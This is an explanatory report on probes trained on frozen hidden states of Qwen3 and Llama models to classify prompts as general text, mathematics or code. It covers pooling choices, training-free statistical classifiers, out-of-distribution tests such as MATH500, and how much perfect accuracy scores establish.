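# Probes on Frozen Language Model Hidden States as Prompt-Domain Classifiers, and What Their Accuracy Shows

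## What is a probe on frozen hidden states, and what is it asked to tell apart?

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal vectors as input and predicts some property of what the network is processing. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples without changing the network's weights. They have used probes to detect parts of speech, sentiment, toxic content and many other properties. The probes in this report classify prompts by domain. A language model processes a prompt, and the probe uses the resulting vectors to predict whether the prompt is general text, mathematics or code.

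Such probes are of practical interest because a company that runs several specialised models needs a way to send each prompt to a suitable one that takes little computation. They are also of scientific interest because a probe that sorts prompts well may reveal something about what the model has computed from them, though how much it reveals is harder to judge than it seems from the accuracy figures. In *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026) trained probes of this kind on models with between 1 and 32 billion weights.

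### From a prompt to hidden states

Suppose a user sends the prompt "Write a program that computes the area of a circle." to Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about 8 billion weights. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 151,669 entries (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). Common words usually get their own token and rare words split into fragments, so this prompt becomes about eleven tokens, counting the full stop but not any markers that a chat interface adds.

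For each token the model looks up a starting vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, and then passes the eleven vectors through 36 layers in turn. (Both figures are in the table of Qwen3 models that Ormerod (2026), in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, provides.) A layer does not replace a vector. It adds two corrections to it, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule, which in words is:

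new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward update works on each token's vector separately. In models of this type, attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, so the vector for "program" can contain information from "Write" and "a" but not from "circle", which comes later. Only the vector at the last position can contain information from the entire prompt.

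A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. This short prompt has 11 tokens and the model has 36 layers, which makes 396 hidden states, or about 1.6 million numbers. In ordinary use, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, the model multiplies the final-layer vector by a matrix to get one score for every entry in the vocabulary, turns those scores into probabilities, and draws the next token from them. The final-layer vector at the last position therefore sets the probabilities for the first token of the reply.

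All of this happens while the model processes the input tokens, before it generates the first new one. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2025) uses the engineers' term for this stage, prefill. A probe on prefill states has access to what the model computed from the prompt but not to any of its answer.

### From many vectors to one label

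A prompt of eleven tokens yields eleven vectors at the final layer, and a prompt of three hundred tokens yields three hundred. A simple classifier needs an input of fixed size. Pooling is the step that turns the many token vectors into one vector, z, and Chen and colleagues do it in two ways. Writing h₁ to h_T for the final-layer vectors of a prompt with T tokens:

- average pooling: z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T
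- last-token pooling: z = h_T

If each vector had only two numbers, a three-token prompt might give (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4). Average pooling turns these into (2, 2), while last-token pooling keeps only (2, 4). The average gives every token equal weight, including early tokens, whose vectors don't depend on the tokens after them. Last-token pooling relies on attention having carried the relevant information to the last token.

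The simplest probe is linear. It computes

softmax(Wz + b)

where W is a table of weights with one row per label and b holds one extra number per label. For three labels and vectors of 4,096 numbers, that makes 12,291 trainable numbers in all. The product Wz + b is a list of three scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2 for general text, 1 for code and 0 for mathematics become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

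Training adjusts W and b to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. For the prompt above, the loss is 0.41 if the correct label is general text and 1.41 if it is code. The higher loss leads to a larger change in the weights. Training repeats this over the labelled prompts until the loss stops falling.

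The other common design puts a layer of intermediate units between the vector and the scores. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it, with the constant terms left out, as

softmax(W₂ g(W₁ z))

where g replaces every negative number with zero. Some authors call this a two-layer probe, after its two weight tables, and others a probe with one hidden layer; Chen and colleagues use the abbreviation MLP, for multilayer perceptron. A linear probe can only divide the space of vectors with flat boundaries. The two-layer probe can bend them, and so can learn rules such as "code if either of these features is present, but not both". It pays for that in size. With 1,000 intermediate units, Hewitt and Liang's default, a three-label probe on Qwen3-8B would have about 4.1 million weights.

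The two-layer probe is also harder to train to a definite answer. Training a linear probe with cross-entropy is a convex problem, which means that any minimum it reaches is as low as the loss can go. Training a two-layer probe has no such guarantee, and two runs from different random starting weights can settle on different solutions.

In both designs, training changes only the probe's weights. The language model is frozen, so its 8 billion weights stay the same. Researchers often run each prompt through the model once, save the vectors to disk, and train the probe on the saved files. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, do this when memory is short. Because each probe is so small, they could try about a hundred configurations per dataset.

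### Where probing comes from

The name "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted linear classifiers at successive layers of image-classification networks to predict what the image showed. They compared these probes to thermometers that take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the deepest layer they tested, with almost no increases along the way. Alain and Bengio preferred linear probes because of the convexity just described, and they thought it was too early to use multi-layer ones.

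Language researchers developed the same idea independently. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors, followed in 2016 by work on the hidden states of a translation system. Early researchers were curious about opaque models and mostly probed for linguistic properties. Belinkov also reviews the method's limits, chiefly that a successful probe does not establish that the model uses the information.

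### Why anyone wants a domain classifier

Interest in domains comes mostly from routing, the practice of choosing which of several models should answer a prompt. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, state the aim precisely. For a prompt x and a candidate model m, the router should pick the model with the highest value of

r(x, m) − λ c(x, m)

where r measures how well the model answers, c is the price of the answer in dollars, and λ sets how much the operator cares about price. Nothing in that formula mentions a domain. A domain label is useful to the extent that prompts in one domain share a best model, and on familiar material they seem to: Torti and colleagues found that a rule which merely looks up the best model for each source dataset competed with far more elaborate routers.

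Hipolito Garcia and colleagues found that last-token hidden states separate questions in mathematics, biomedicine, law and the humanities. A classifier built on those states chose models well enough to beat domain-specific fine-tuned models by 12.3% in accuracy. *ScoutRoute* (2026) describes a system that also predicts the domain first, then applies one selection rule to mathematics and code and another to general questions. Its domain classifier uses weighted word counts instead of hidden states, so probes compete with a method that needs less compute.

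Hidden states are attractive for classification because a serving model computes them anyway. A linear probe on Qwen3-8B needs about 12,000 multiplications per prompt and the two-layer version about 4 million, while prefill for even an eleven-token prompt takes tens of billions. Meyoyan and Del Corro make the same case for safety filtering, where the usual alternative is a separate guard model with 7 or 8 billion weights; their smallest probe adds about 3,000 weights. Getting the label takes almost no extra computation if the model that processes the prompt also answers it, but if the router hands the prompt to a different model, that model has to run its own prefill and the first prefill becomes additional work.

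### Domain and task identity

So far "domain" has meant the kind of text a prompt consists of. An operator often cares about something else, namely what the user wants done, which is the prompt's task identity. The two coincide often enough that it is easy to treat them as one thing, but they can come apart:

| Prompt | Domain of the text | Task identity |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a program that computes the area of a circle." | General text | Write code |
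| "Which company developed Fortran, and who first used it?" | General text | Answer a history question |
| A pasted Python function with no other words | Code | None stated |

The circle prompt is in ordinary English and contains no code, but it should go to a coding model. A probe that labels its domain correctly would send it to the wrong model. (The prompt also has some mathematical vocabulary, so a strict labeller could dispute its label in the middle column.) The Fortran question mentions a programming language but doesn't ask for any programming. The user who pasted the function may want an explanation, a bug fix or a translation into another language, and nothing in the text indicates which.

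Chen and colleagues call their labels "intent", which sounds like task identity, but their probes seem better described as domain classifiers. When they gave a language model the same classification task in words, for comparison with the probes, they defined code as text that is "primarily programming code or pseudocode" and general text as natural language that is mainly neither mathematics nor code. By those definitions the circle prompt is general text, though it might count as code under the broader wording in their abstract, which refers to what a prompt "primarily concerns". Their training examples for code also fit the narrower definition, since they are finished solutions with no request attached. Any claim about what users want therefore needs separate evidence.

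### Two kinds of test

A probe's accuracy also depends on where the test prompts come from. An in-distribution test uses new prompts from the same dataset as the training prompts. For example, a probe might be trained to recognize mathematics prompts using part of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and then tested on other GSM8K problems. An out-of-distribution test uses prompts from a different dataset with the same label. MATH500, a set of 500 problems from another mathematics benchmark, provides such a test for a probe trained on GSM8K.

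The in-distribution test is easier because problems from one dataset tend to share a length, tone and layout, so a probe can score well by recognising the dataset instead of the mathematics. Torti and colleagues measured how tightly prompts from the same dataset cluster in a benchmark made of seven datasets. They used a text encoder, a model trained to place texts of similar meaning close together. On average, 95.5% of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own dataset.

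They then removed each dataset from training in turn and tested on it, a severe out-of-distribution test. A router that copied the choices made for a prompt's nearest neighbours now averaged 0.6615 on their scale of answer quality less cost, no better than the 0.6618 from always using the single best model. When they replaced the encoder's vectors with last-token hidden states from a frozen Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same neighbour rule scored 0.7007. That is encouraging for hidden states, although the router was choosing models rather than naming domains.

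A deployed classifier may also receive prompts that fit none of its labels. *Qwen Goes Brrr* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to answer questions about Ukrainian documents. The entry used a language model to assign each question to a domain, then searched only that domain's documents. The assignment was nearly perfect on the two domains visible during development, and the entry ranked first. When the final round added a third domain, the model sent questions to the wrong document collection, the system had no way to recover, and the entry fell to fifth. This classifier was a prompted model, not a probe, but a three-label probe has the same weakness. Its softmax probabilities always sum to one over its three labels, so it still classifies a legal contract or sheet music as general text, mathematics or code.

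## How accurately do probes separate general text, mathematics and code?

Trained probes nearly always identify the correct domain of new prompts that resemble their training prompts. Chen and colleagues trained three kinds of probe on seven language models and tested each on three sets of such prompts. Of the 63 resulting average accuracies, 58 are 99% or higher, and the other five are between 78% and 98.7%. But much cruder methods do almost as well on the same prompts, so the accuracies are high partly because the task is easy.

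### The prompts and the probes

Five of the models belong to the Qwen3 family. Four of these have 1.7, 4, 8 and 32 billion weights and can follow instructions. The fifth, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, is a version of the smallest that Alibaba trained only to predict text. The remaining two are Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned counterpart. On each model Chen and colleagues trained these probes:

- Avg-MLP, a two-layer probe on average-pooled vectors
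- Tail-MLP, a two-layer probe on the last token's vector
- Avg-Linear, a linear probe on average-pooled vectors

The training set had 4,165 prompts, each cut off at 512 tokens. The mathematics prompts were 2,000 GSM8K problems, and the code prompts were 2,000 finished solutions from Magicoder, a collection of programs in several languages. The general text prompts were 165 multiple-choice questions on European history from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects.

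General text therefore makes up only 4% of the training prompts, and all of it is history exam questions, so the probes learned to tell history questions from word problems and programs. These tests can't show whether the probes recognise general text more broadly, because the general-text test prompts are 204 MMLU questions on US history, which differ from the training questions in subject but not in format.

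The other tests that resemble the training data are 1,319 further GSM8K problems and 5,000 further Magicoder solutions. The two out-of-distribution tests are HumanEval for code and MATH500 for mathematics. HumanEval has 164 exercises, each giving the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do. On MATH500, the probes' average accuracy ranges from 31% to 99%, depending partly on how the probe pools the token vectors.

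Each test set contains prompts from only one domain, so a classifier that labelled everything as mathematics would score 100% on GSM8K. A high score on one domain therefore means little unless the scores on the others are high too. Chen and colleagues ran everything with three random seeds and report the mean and standard deviation.

### The vectors that the probes read

The probes' input is not, strictly speaking, a hidden state. Chen and colleagues use the output of a weight matrix inside the last block,

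y = Wz

where z is the vector that enters the matrix for one token and W is the matrix. They describe the matrix as the model's final projection layer. If that means the matrix at the end of the block's feed-forward part, then y is the last correction that the model adds to the hidden state, not the total after the addition.

They also rescale both factors "to stabilize training". They divide z by its own length, so that every token's input has length 1, and W by the root mean square of its entries. Rescaling W multiplies every vector by the same constant, so it cannot affect which prompts are separable. Rescaling z changes the information available to the probe by removing differences in length between the incoming vectors and keeping only their direction. This prevents a token with an unusually long vector from dominating the average through its length alone.

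The accuracies are for probes on y, a processed output of the last block, so a probe on the raw hidden states might do somewhat better or worse. The result is still just as useful for classification, because y is available during prefill too.

### Results on the three domains

Magicoder gave the probes no trouble: every average is at least 99.87%. On the US history questions the averages run from 98.69% to 100%, and 17 of the 21 are exactly 100%. The variation is in GSM8K and HumanEval (all figures are percentages):

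| Model | GSM8K, Avg-MLP | GSM8K, Tail-MLP | GSM8K, Avg-Linear | HumanEval, Avg-MLP | HumanEval, Tail-MLP | HumanEval, Avg-Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.00 | 99.95 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.59 | 100.00 | 99.80 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 78.09 | 100.00 | 79.76 | 99.80 | 84.55 | 99.59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.97 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.80 | 100.00 | 99.80 |
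| Qwen3-4B | 99.95 | 100.00 | 99.90 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.42 | 99.82 | 99.57 | 99.59 | 98.58 | 100.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.88 | 99.39 | 98.61 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

The HumanEval results are the more impressive half of the table. The probes were trained on finished programs, but most of them still classified HumanEval prompts, which give a function's opening line followed by an English description, as code.

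Probes on larger models are not more accurate here. Probes on the 1-billion-parameter Llama models score at or near 100% throughout, so the hidden states of small models already contain enough information to separate the three domains. Avg-MLP on Qwen3-32B, by comparison, misclassifies about one GSM8K problem in 25.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base is the main exception. Avg-MLP averages 78.09% on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 31.54 points over three runs. Because no run can exceed 100%, those two numbers nearly fix the individual results: one run scored close to 42%, and the other two averaged about 96%. Tail-MLP's 84.55% on HumanEval, with a standard deviation of 26.76 points, fits two perfect runs and one in which the probe classified 88 of the 164 exercises correctly. An operator who trained a single probe on this model could therefore have got an accuracy well above the mean or very far below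 it.

On the same model, the linear probe Avg-Linear scored 79.76% on GSM8K. Unlucky training doesn't explain this, because the standard deviation was only 0.53 and the probe missed about a fifth of the problems in every run. The result is strange for a probe trained on 2,000 problems from the same collection, and the cause is unclear. The model did contain the necessary information, since Tail-MLP recognised every GSM8K problem in all three runs. The lack of instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the other base model, Llama-3.2-1B, shows nothing similar.

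Earlier work does not offer a second measurement to compare with these. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues reported how often the models chosen by their classifier answered correctly, but not how often its domain labels were right. The two can differ a lot. A perfect labeller would send every GSM8K problem to the mathematics-tuned model, which answered 40% of them correctly. The models chosen by their classifier answered 56% correctly, so it must have sent many of the problems to a different model.

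### How much a perfect score establishes

Many of the entries are exactly 100%, and some of the test sets are small. Suppose a probe's true error rate on prompts of a given kind is p. The probability that it makes no errors on n independent prompts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this probability 5%. For moderately large n, that value is close to 3/n:

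| Test set | Prompts | Error rate still compatible with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.8% |
| US history | 204 | 1.5% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.23% |
| Magicoder | 5,000 | 0.06% |

A probe that classifies all 204 history questions correctly could still misclassify 15,000 out of a million such prompts. Repeating the training with three seeds doesn't lower this limit, because every run uses the same 204 questions. The seeds instead measure how much the result varies between training runs.

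Most of the small differences between probes on these two sets are also due to single prompts. A HumanEval entry of 99.80% means that one run out of three got one exercise wrong, which is no reason to prefer a probe with 100.00%. The calculation also covers only prompts drawn from the same source as the test set, so it puts no limit on the error rate for general text other than history questions.

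### One layer or two

Chen and colleagues describe the linear probe as comparable to the two-layer probe but slightly less accurate. On the three domains there is little sign of this difference, so a linear boundary is enough to separate them. Avg-Linear equals or beats Avg-MLP on GSM8K in six of the seven models, and on HumanEval the two probes differ by at most one exercise per run.

Linear probes on hidden states have also worked well with other labels. In *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), a linear probe separated clusters of instructions for different tasks with over 98% accuracy. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) compares a linear probe with two-layer probes of several sizes for choosing between models, and the linear probe did as well or better.

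The extra layer helps a little on a harder task. When Chen and colleagues used the probes to sort mathematics problems into seven subfields, Avg-MLP's average was half a point to two points higher than Avg-Linear's in every model. For the three-domain task, the simpler linear probe seems the better choice.

### Asking the model directly

The obvious alternative to a probe is to ask the model for the label. Chen and colleagues wrote a prompt that describes the three categories in a sentence each and requests a single letter in reply. The two Llama models did not produce valid answers. Among the Qwen3 models, with no examples in the prompt, the results were uneven:

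| Model | GSM8K | Magicoder | US history | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 90.60 | 81.03 | 4.41 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.18 | 97.38 | 82.19 | 99.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.84 | 99.47 | 95.42 | 100.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.67 | 99.42 | 99.67 | 100.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.91 | 98.69 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

When asked to classify GSM8K problems, Qwen3-1.7B gave the expected label for only half of them, although all three probes on its internal vectors recognised nearly all of them. A small model's vectors can evidently separate the domains much better than its answers do. At 8 billion weights, asking the model works as well as probing it, but takes far more computation because the model has to process the instructions along with the user's text and then generate a reply.

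The 32-billion-weight model did worse on GSM8K than the 8-billion one. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised its score from 86.91% to 97.80%, which suggests that the difficulty was partly in how the categories were defined. A GSM8K problem is a short story in plain English and could reasonably be called general text. The prompt lists word problems under mathematics, but only those "where the main focus is on mathematics". Probes don't face this ambiguity because they are trained on 2,000 labelled examples that show which category such problems belong to.

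The same pattern appears on an unrelated labelling task. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on two 8-billion-parameter models identified which capabilities a query calls for with 92.5% and 94.0% accuracy. Asking the same models, with four examples, gave 60% and 68%.

### Classification without training

Chen and colleagues also propose two methods that involve no training in the usual sense. Both record simple statistics of the vectors y for each domain, compute the same statistics for a new prompt, and choose the domain whose statistics are closest.

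VecStat keeps a mean and a variance for every coordinate. For a prompt of T tokens these are

S = (1/T) Σ yₜ

Q = (1/(T − 1)) Σ (yₜ − S)²

where the squaring applies to each coordinate separately. S is the same average that Avg-MLP and Avg-Linear take as input. To compare a prompt with a domain, VecStat treats each as a bell curve in every coordinate and adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With mean m and variance v for the prompt, and M and V for the domain, the divergence in one coordinate is

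½ [ ln(V/v) + (v + (m − M)²)/V − 1 ]

It is zero when the two curves are identical and grows as they move apart. A second version of VecStat leaves out the variances and assigns the prompt to the domain whose mean vector makes the smallest angle with the prompt's.

NormStat compresses much further. It replaces each token's vector, with its thousands of coordinates, by a single number:

rₜ = ‖yₜ‖ / √d

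where ‖yₜ‖ is the length of the vector and d is the number of coordinates. It then takes the mean and variance of these numbers over the tokens and applies the divergence formula once. Suppose a prompt has a mean of 1.3, the stored means are 1.5 for general text, 1.2 for code and 1.0 for mathematics, and all the variances are 0.04. The divergences are then 0.5, 0.125 and 1.125, so NormStat would label the prompt as code.

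This length can reflect subject matter even after the lengths of the incoming vectors have been removed, because it still depends on their directions. With z and W rescaled as described, a random direction z gives an r of about 1, and a higher value means that the incoming vector points in directions that W amplifies. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2025), in *PLoP*, had already used almost the same quantity to decide where in a model to attach small trainable modules. They found that it differs between mathematics, code, history and logic questions, and is higher for history than for mathematics. They suggest that the training data contained more text resembling ordinary language, and that weights come to respond more strongly to the kinds of input they were trained on.

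### When one number per token is enough

NormStat does surprisingly well on familiar prompts. Across the seven models, it recognised 96% to 99.9% of the Magicoder solutions, 92% to 100% of the history questions, and 80% to 100% of the GSM8K problems. The three domains are so different that the overall strength of the model's response is enough to sort most prompts correctly. A trained probe can use thousands of coordinates, but it could score 99% on this task without detecting anything subtle in them.

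NormStat's accuracy on HumanEval falls to 10% with Qwen3-8B and 25% with Qwen3-32B. The trained probes stay near 100%, so they use information beyond response strength, and that information carries over from complete programs to function headers.

A test on programming languages shows more systematically how limited the lengths are. Chen and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 Magicoder solutions in each of nine languages. Avg-MLP and VecStat identified the language of new solutions with around 99% accuracy or better, while NormStat reached 49% to 60%, depending on the model. Guessing would give 11%, so the lengths carry some information about the language, but far too little to identify it reliably.

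A theorem in the same paper explains how this could happen. The vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3) point in different directions but have the same length. Suppose that the tokens of two classes scatter equally around two mean vectors μ₁ and μ₂ of the same length, with variance σ² in every coordinate. A rotation then turns one class into the other without changing any length, so a method that sees only lengths is wrong half the time, however long the prompt. The best method that sees directions has an error rate of at most

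exp(−T ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / 8σ²)

If the two means are one σ apart, this is below 0.2% at 50 tokens. If instead both classes have a mean of zero and differ only in how widely their tokens scatter, only the vectors' lengths help separate them. A prompt's tokens depend on one another, so real vectors don't follow either idealised case, but the results are consistent with programming languages differing mainly in direction and the three broad domains also differing in strength of response.

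Comparisons between these methods and the probes need care because they read different vectors. The probes read one matrix in the last block, while VecStat and NormStat read every linear module in the model and average the resulting scores. With seven such modules per layer, that is 252 in Qwen3-8B and 448 in Qwen3-32B. NormStat's "one number per token" is therefore one number per token for each module. If VecStat beats a probe on some test, the reason might be that it involves no training or that it has access to the earlier layers. Chen and colleagues did not train a probe on all the modules, which would have separated the two explanations.

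Skipping training makes it easier to add a domain. With NormStat, an operator runs some examples from the new domain through the model and stores their statistics, whereas a trained probe has to be retrained on all the domains. For 1,000 classes on Qwen3-32B, Chen and colleagues put NormStat's storage at 1.7 megabytes. Saving the vectors needed to retrain a probe would take about 20 gigabytes, though the difference would matter little with only three domains.

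### Where accuracy stops saturating

A task can't rank the methods if nearly all of them score 99% on it. The results for Qwen3-8B show which tasks are hard enough to rank them. The last column gives the unweighted average over seven mathematical subfields. RoBERTa is an older and much smaller language encoder that Chen and colleagues trained in full on the same labelled texts.

| Method | GSM8K | US history | Nine programming languages | Five natural languages | Seven mathematical subfields |
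|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avg-MLP | 99.42 | 100.00 | 99.97 | 99.92 | 79.1 |
| Tail-MLP | 99.82 | 100.00 | 99.66 | 99.88 | 75.8 |
| Avg-Linear | 99.57 | 100.00 | 99.97 | 99.94 | 77.7 |
| VecStat (angle) | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.34 | 99.68 | 54.8 |
| NormStat | 85.14 | 99.51 | 56.39 | 90.09 | 33.3 |
| Asking the model, no examples | 99.67 | 99.67 | 98.89 | 81.72 | 58.5 |
| RoBERTa | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.97 | 99.92 | 77.2 |

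The natural languages were English, Japanese, Moroccan Arabic, Sinhala and Tamil. Three of these have their own scripts, so high accuracy is unsurprising. The model's low accuracy when asked to name the language comes almost entirely from Sinhala. Qwen3-8B correctly named the language of 14% of the Sinhala texts, while Avg-MLP, using that model's vectors, identified 99.99% of them.

The mathematics subfields are the only categories that are difficult for every method in the table to separate. The problems come from mathematics competitions and are labelled algebra, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra, number theory, prealgebra or precalculus. Chen and colleagues trained on 800 problems per subfield. The prompts are all mathematics, from the same source and in much the same style, so they lack the broad differences that separate a history question from a program.

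Avg-MLP's average improves with model size only up to Qwen3-8B. It rises from 70.2% on Llama-3.2-1B to 76.8% on Qwen3-1.7B and 79.1% on Qwen3-8B, then falls to 78.7% on Qwen3-32B. That 0.4-point drop is well within the variation between runs, which is often three or four points for a single subfield.

On Qwen3-8B, Avg-MLP leads VecStat by 24 points, but Chen and colleagues' linear probe, Avg-Linear, trails Avg-MLP by only 1.4. This suggests that most of the gain comes from learning how much weight to give each coordinate. VecStat compares a prompt with the average of each subfield and gives no extra weight to the coordinates that distinguish neighbouring subfields. Chen and colleagues instead conclude that closely related topics benefit from non-linear transformations learned in training.

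Prealgebra shows the difference most clearly. VecStat recognised 2% of prealgebra problems, far fewer than random guessing would, while Avg-MLP recognised 53%. Prealgebra was still Avg-MLP's worst subfield by more than 20 percentage points. VecStat probably did badly because prealgebra is a level of difficulty more than a topic. It includes easy problems about numbers, shapes and counting, and each of these may lie closer to the average of some other subfield than to the prealgebra average.

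Some of those errors probably come from the labels rather than the probe. The people who compiled the problems chose where to draw the line between prealgebra and algebra, and a mathematician who had never seen their labels would disagree with some of them. Qwen3-8B scores 19% on prealgebra when asked for the topic, about what one would expect from a model that can distinguish the topics reasonably well but hasn't learned this convention. Without measuring how often human experts agree with the labels, we can't tell how far 79% is from the best achievable score.

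RoBERTa has no access to the larger model's vectors, yet it matches the probes in every column, including the subfields, where it is within two points of the best probe. On prompts like the training prompts, the hidden states of an 8-billion-weight model therefore offer little or no gain in accuracy over a small encoder trained on the text itself. The main reason to use them on such prompts is to save computation.

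## How does the choice of tokens and layer change the result?

Average pooling and last-token pooling give nearly the same accuracy on prompts like those in the training data, but their accuracy can differ widely on MATH500, a set of competition problems from outside it. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Chen and colleagues' two-layer probe correctly classified 41% of those problems using the average of the token vectors and 99% using the last token's vector. But averaging does slightly better on several other tasks, and studies of other kinds of text have mostly found it better when the model is frozen. Less evidence is available on the choice of layer, but it suggests that a classifier may not need the last layer.

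### What each kind of pooling keeps

For a linear probe, averaging the vectors and scoring the result is the same as scoring every token and averaging the scores:

Wz + b = (1/T) Σ (Whₜ + b)

Here z is the average of the T token vectors hₜ. If three tokens have scores of 2, −1 and 5 for mathematics, the prompt's score is their average, 2. Every token has equal weight, so one misleading token has little effect in a long prompt. The equation doesn't hold exactly for the two-layer probe, which takes the same average as input but then applies a non-linear step.

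Last-token pooling uses a single score, from a vector into which attention has gathered information from the earlier tokens. Which information arrives there depends on the model's training. Language models learn to predict the next token, so the last vector tends to contain whatever helps with that prediction. After a word problem that ends in a question, the next token probably begins a solution, and information about the kind of problem is useful. After a finished program, the most useful information may be that nothing more needs to follow. (For training programs longer than the 512-token limit, the "last token" is wherever the cut fell.)

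### Why more tokens usually help

Averaging works for the same reason that a poll of a thousand people is more accurate than a poll of ten. The theorem described earlier, in which independent tokens scatter around one mean per class, gives only an upper bound on the best classifier's error rate. Chen and colleagues' proof also contains the exact value:

Φ(−√T ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ / 2σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With the two means one standard deviation apart, the figures are:

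| Tokens | Exact error rate | Upper bound in the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 88% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 29% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 0.19% |
| 100 | 0.00003% | 0.0004% |

The classifier's error rate falls from almost one in three prompts with one token to less than one in a million with 100 tokens.

Real tokens are not independent. The tokens of one prompt share a topic and a style, and attention copies information from earlier tokens into later ones. When one token's score is misleading, the others are therefore likely to be misleading in the same way. If the scores of any two tokens have a correlation of ρ, then averaging T of them is only as good as averaging

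T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.1, 100 tokens are worth about nine, and the error rate in the example is 6.5% instead of less than one in a million. Even an endless prompt would be worth only ten independent tokens, so the error rate could never fall below 5.7%.

This limit may not matter much for broad domains, since a few dozen tokens seem to be enough. Chen and colleagues varied the maximum prompt length on Qwen3-1.7B. VecStat, the training-free method based on average vectors, was close to its best accuracy at 32 tokens. NormStat, which uses only vector lengths, needed about 128.

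Averaging removes only random errors, so it can make a probe less accurate when the mean token score shifts. Suppose that in the training data the mathematics tokens have a mean score of 0.5 and the code tokens −0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the probe chooses mathematics whenever the average is above zero. Mathematics problems from a new source then contain enough unfamiliar notation to lower their mean token score to −0.1. A probe that reads one token gets 54% of these problems wrong, while a probe that averages 100 independent tokens gets 84% wrong, because the average varies less around −0.1 and so falls below zero more often.

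### Familiar and unfamiliar mathematics

Something similar may have happened on MATH500. The probes learned mathematics from the word problems in GSM8K, while competition problems contain far more formulas. The first two columns of figures show accuracy on MATH500, with the standard deviation over three runs. The last two show average accuracy on the seven mathematical subfields, where the training and test problems came from the same collection. (All figures are percentages.)

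| Model | MATH500, Avg-MLP | MATH500, Tail-MLP | Subfields, Avg-MLP | Subfields, Tail-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64.33 ± 8.33 | 98.93 ± 0.42 | 70.2 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 72.40 ± 2.91 | 94.53 ± 0.42 | 74.6 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 40.60 ± 19.91 | 99.00 ± 0.00 | 76.9 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 78.33 ± 1.67 | 99.00 ± 0.00 | 76.8 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.27 ± 4.39 | 92.27 ± 1.17 | 77.0 | 72.9 |
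| Qwen3-8B | 77.27 ± 11.02 | 81.20 ± 9.72 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.87 ± 5.22 | 96.80 ± 0.40 | 78.7 | 74.1 |

On MATH500, the last token gives higher accuracy in all seven models, averaging 94.5% against 71.3%. Its 4-point lead on Qwen3-8B is too small to mean much, since the runs vary by about 10 points. Qwen3-8B is also the only model on which the linear probe on averaged vectors, at 83.0%, beats the last token. On the other six, the linear probe's accuracy ranges from 31% to 88%.

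The averaging probes also vary more from run to run in most cases. One would expect this if many MATH500 problems lie close to the learned boundary, since a small shift in the boundary would then change many labels.

But averaging can't be the whole explanation. VecStat also uses averages, and the version that compares angles scored between 77.6% and 96.8% on MATH500, higher than Avg-MLP in every model. The averages evidently contain information that Avg-MLP does not use well. VecStat could be doing better because it skips training or because it has access to the earlier layers.

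The last token's advantage on unfamiliar prompts appears only on MATH500. It has no such advantage on the unfamiliar code prompts in HumanEval, where the only large failure came from using the last token on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Its success on MATH500 could also have a shallow cause, such as similar punctuation at the end of the familiar and unfamiliar mathematics problems.

Frozen hidden states did show one benefit on MATH500 that was not visible on the familiar prompts. RoBERTa, the small encoder, matched the probes on those prompts but averaged only 42% on MATH500.

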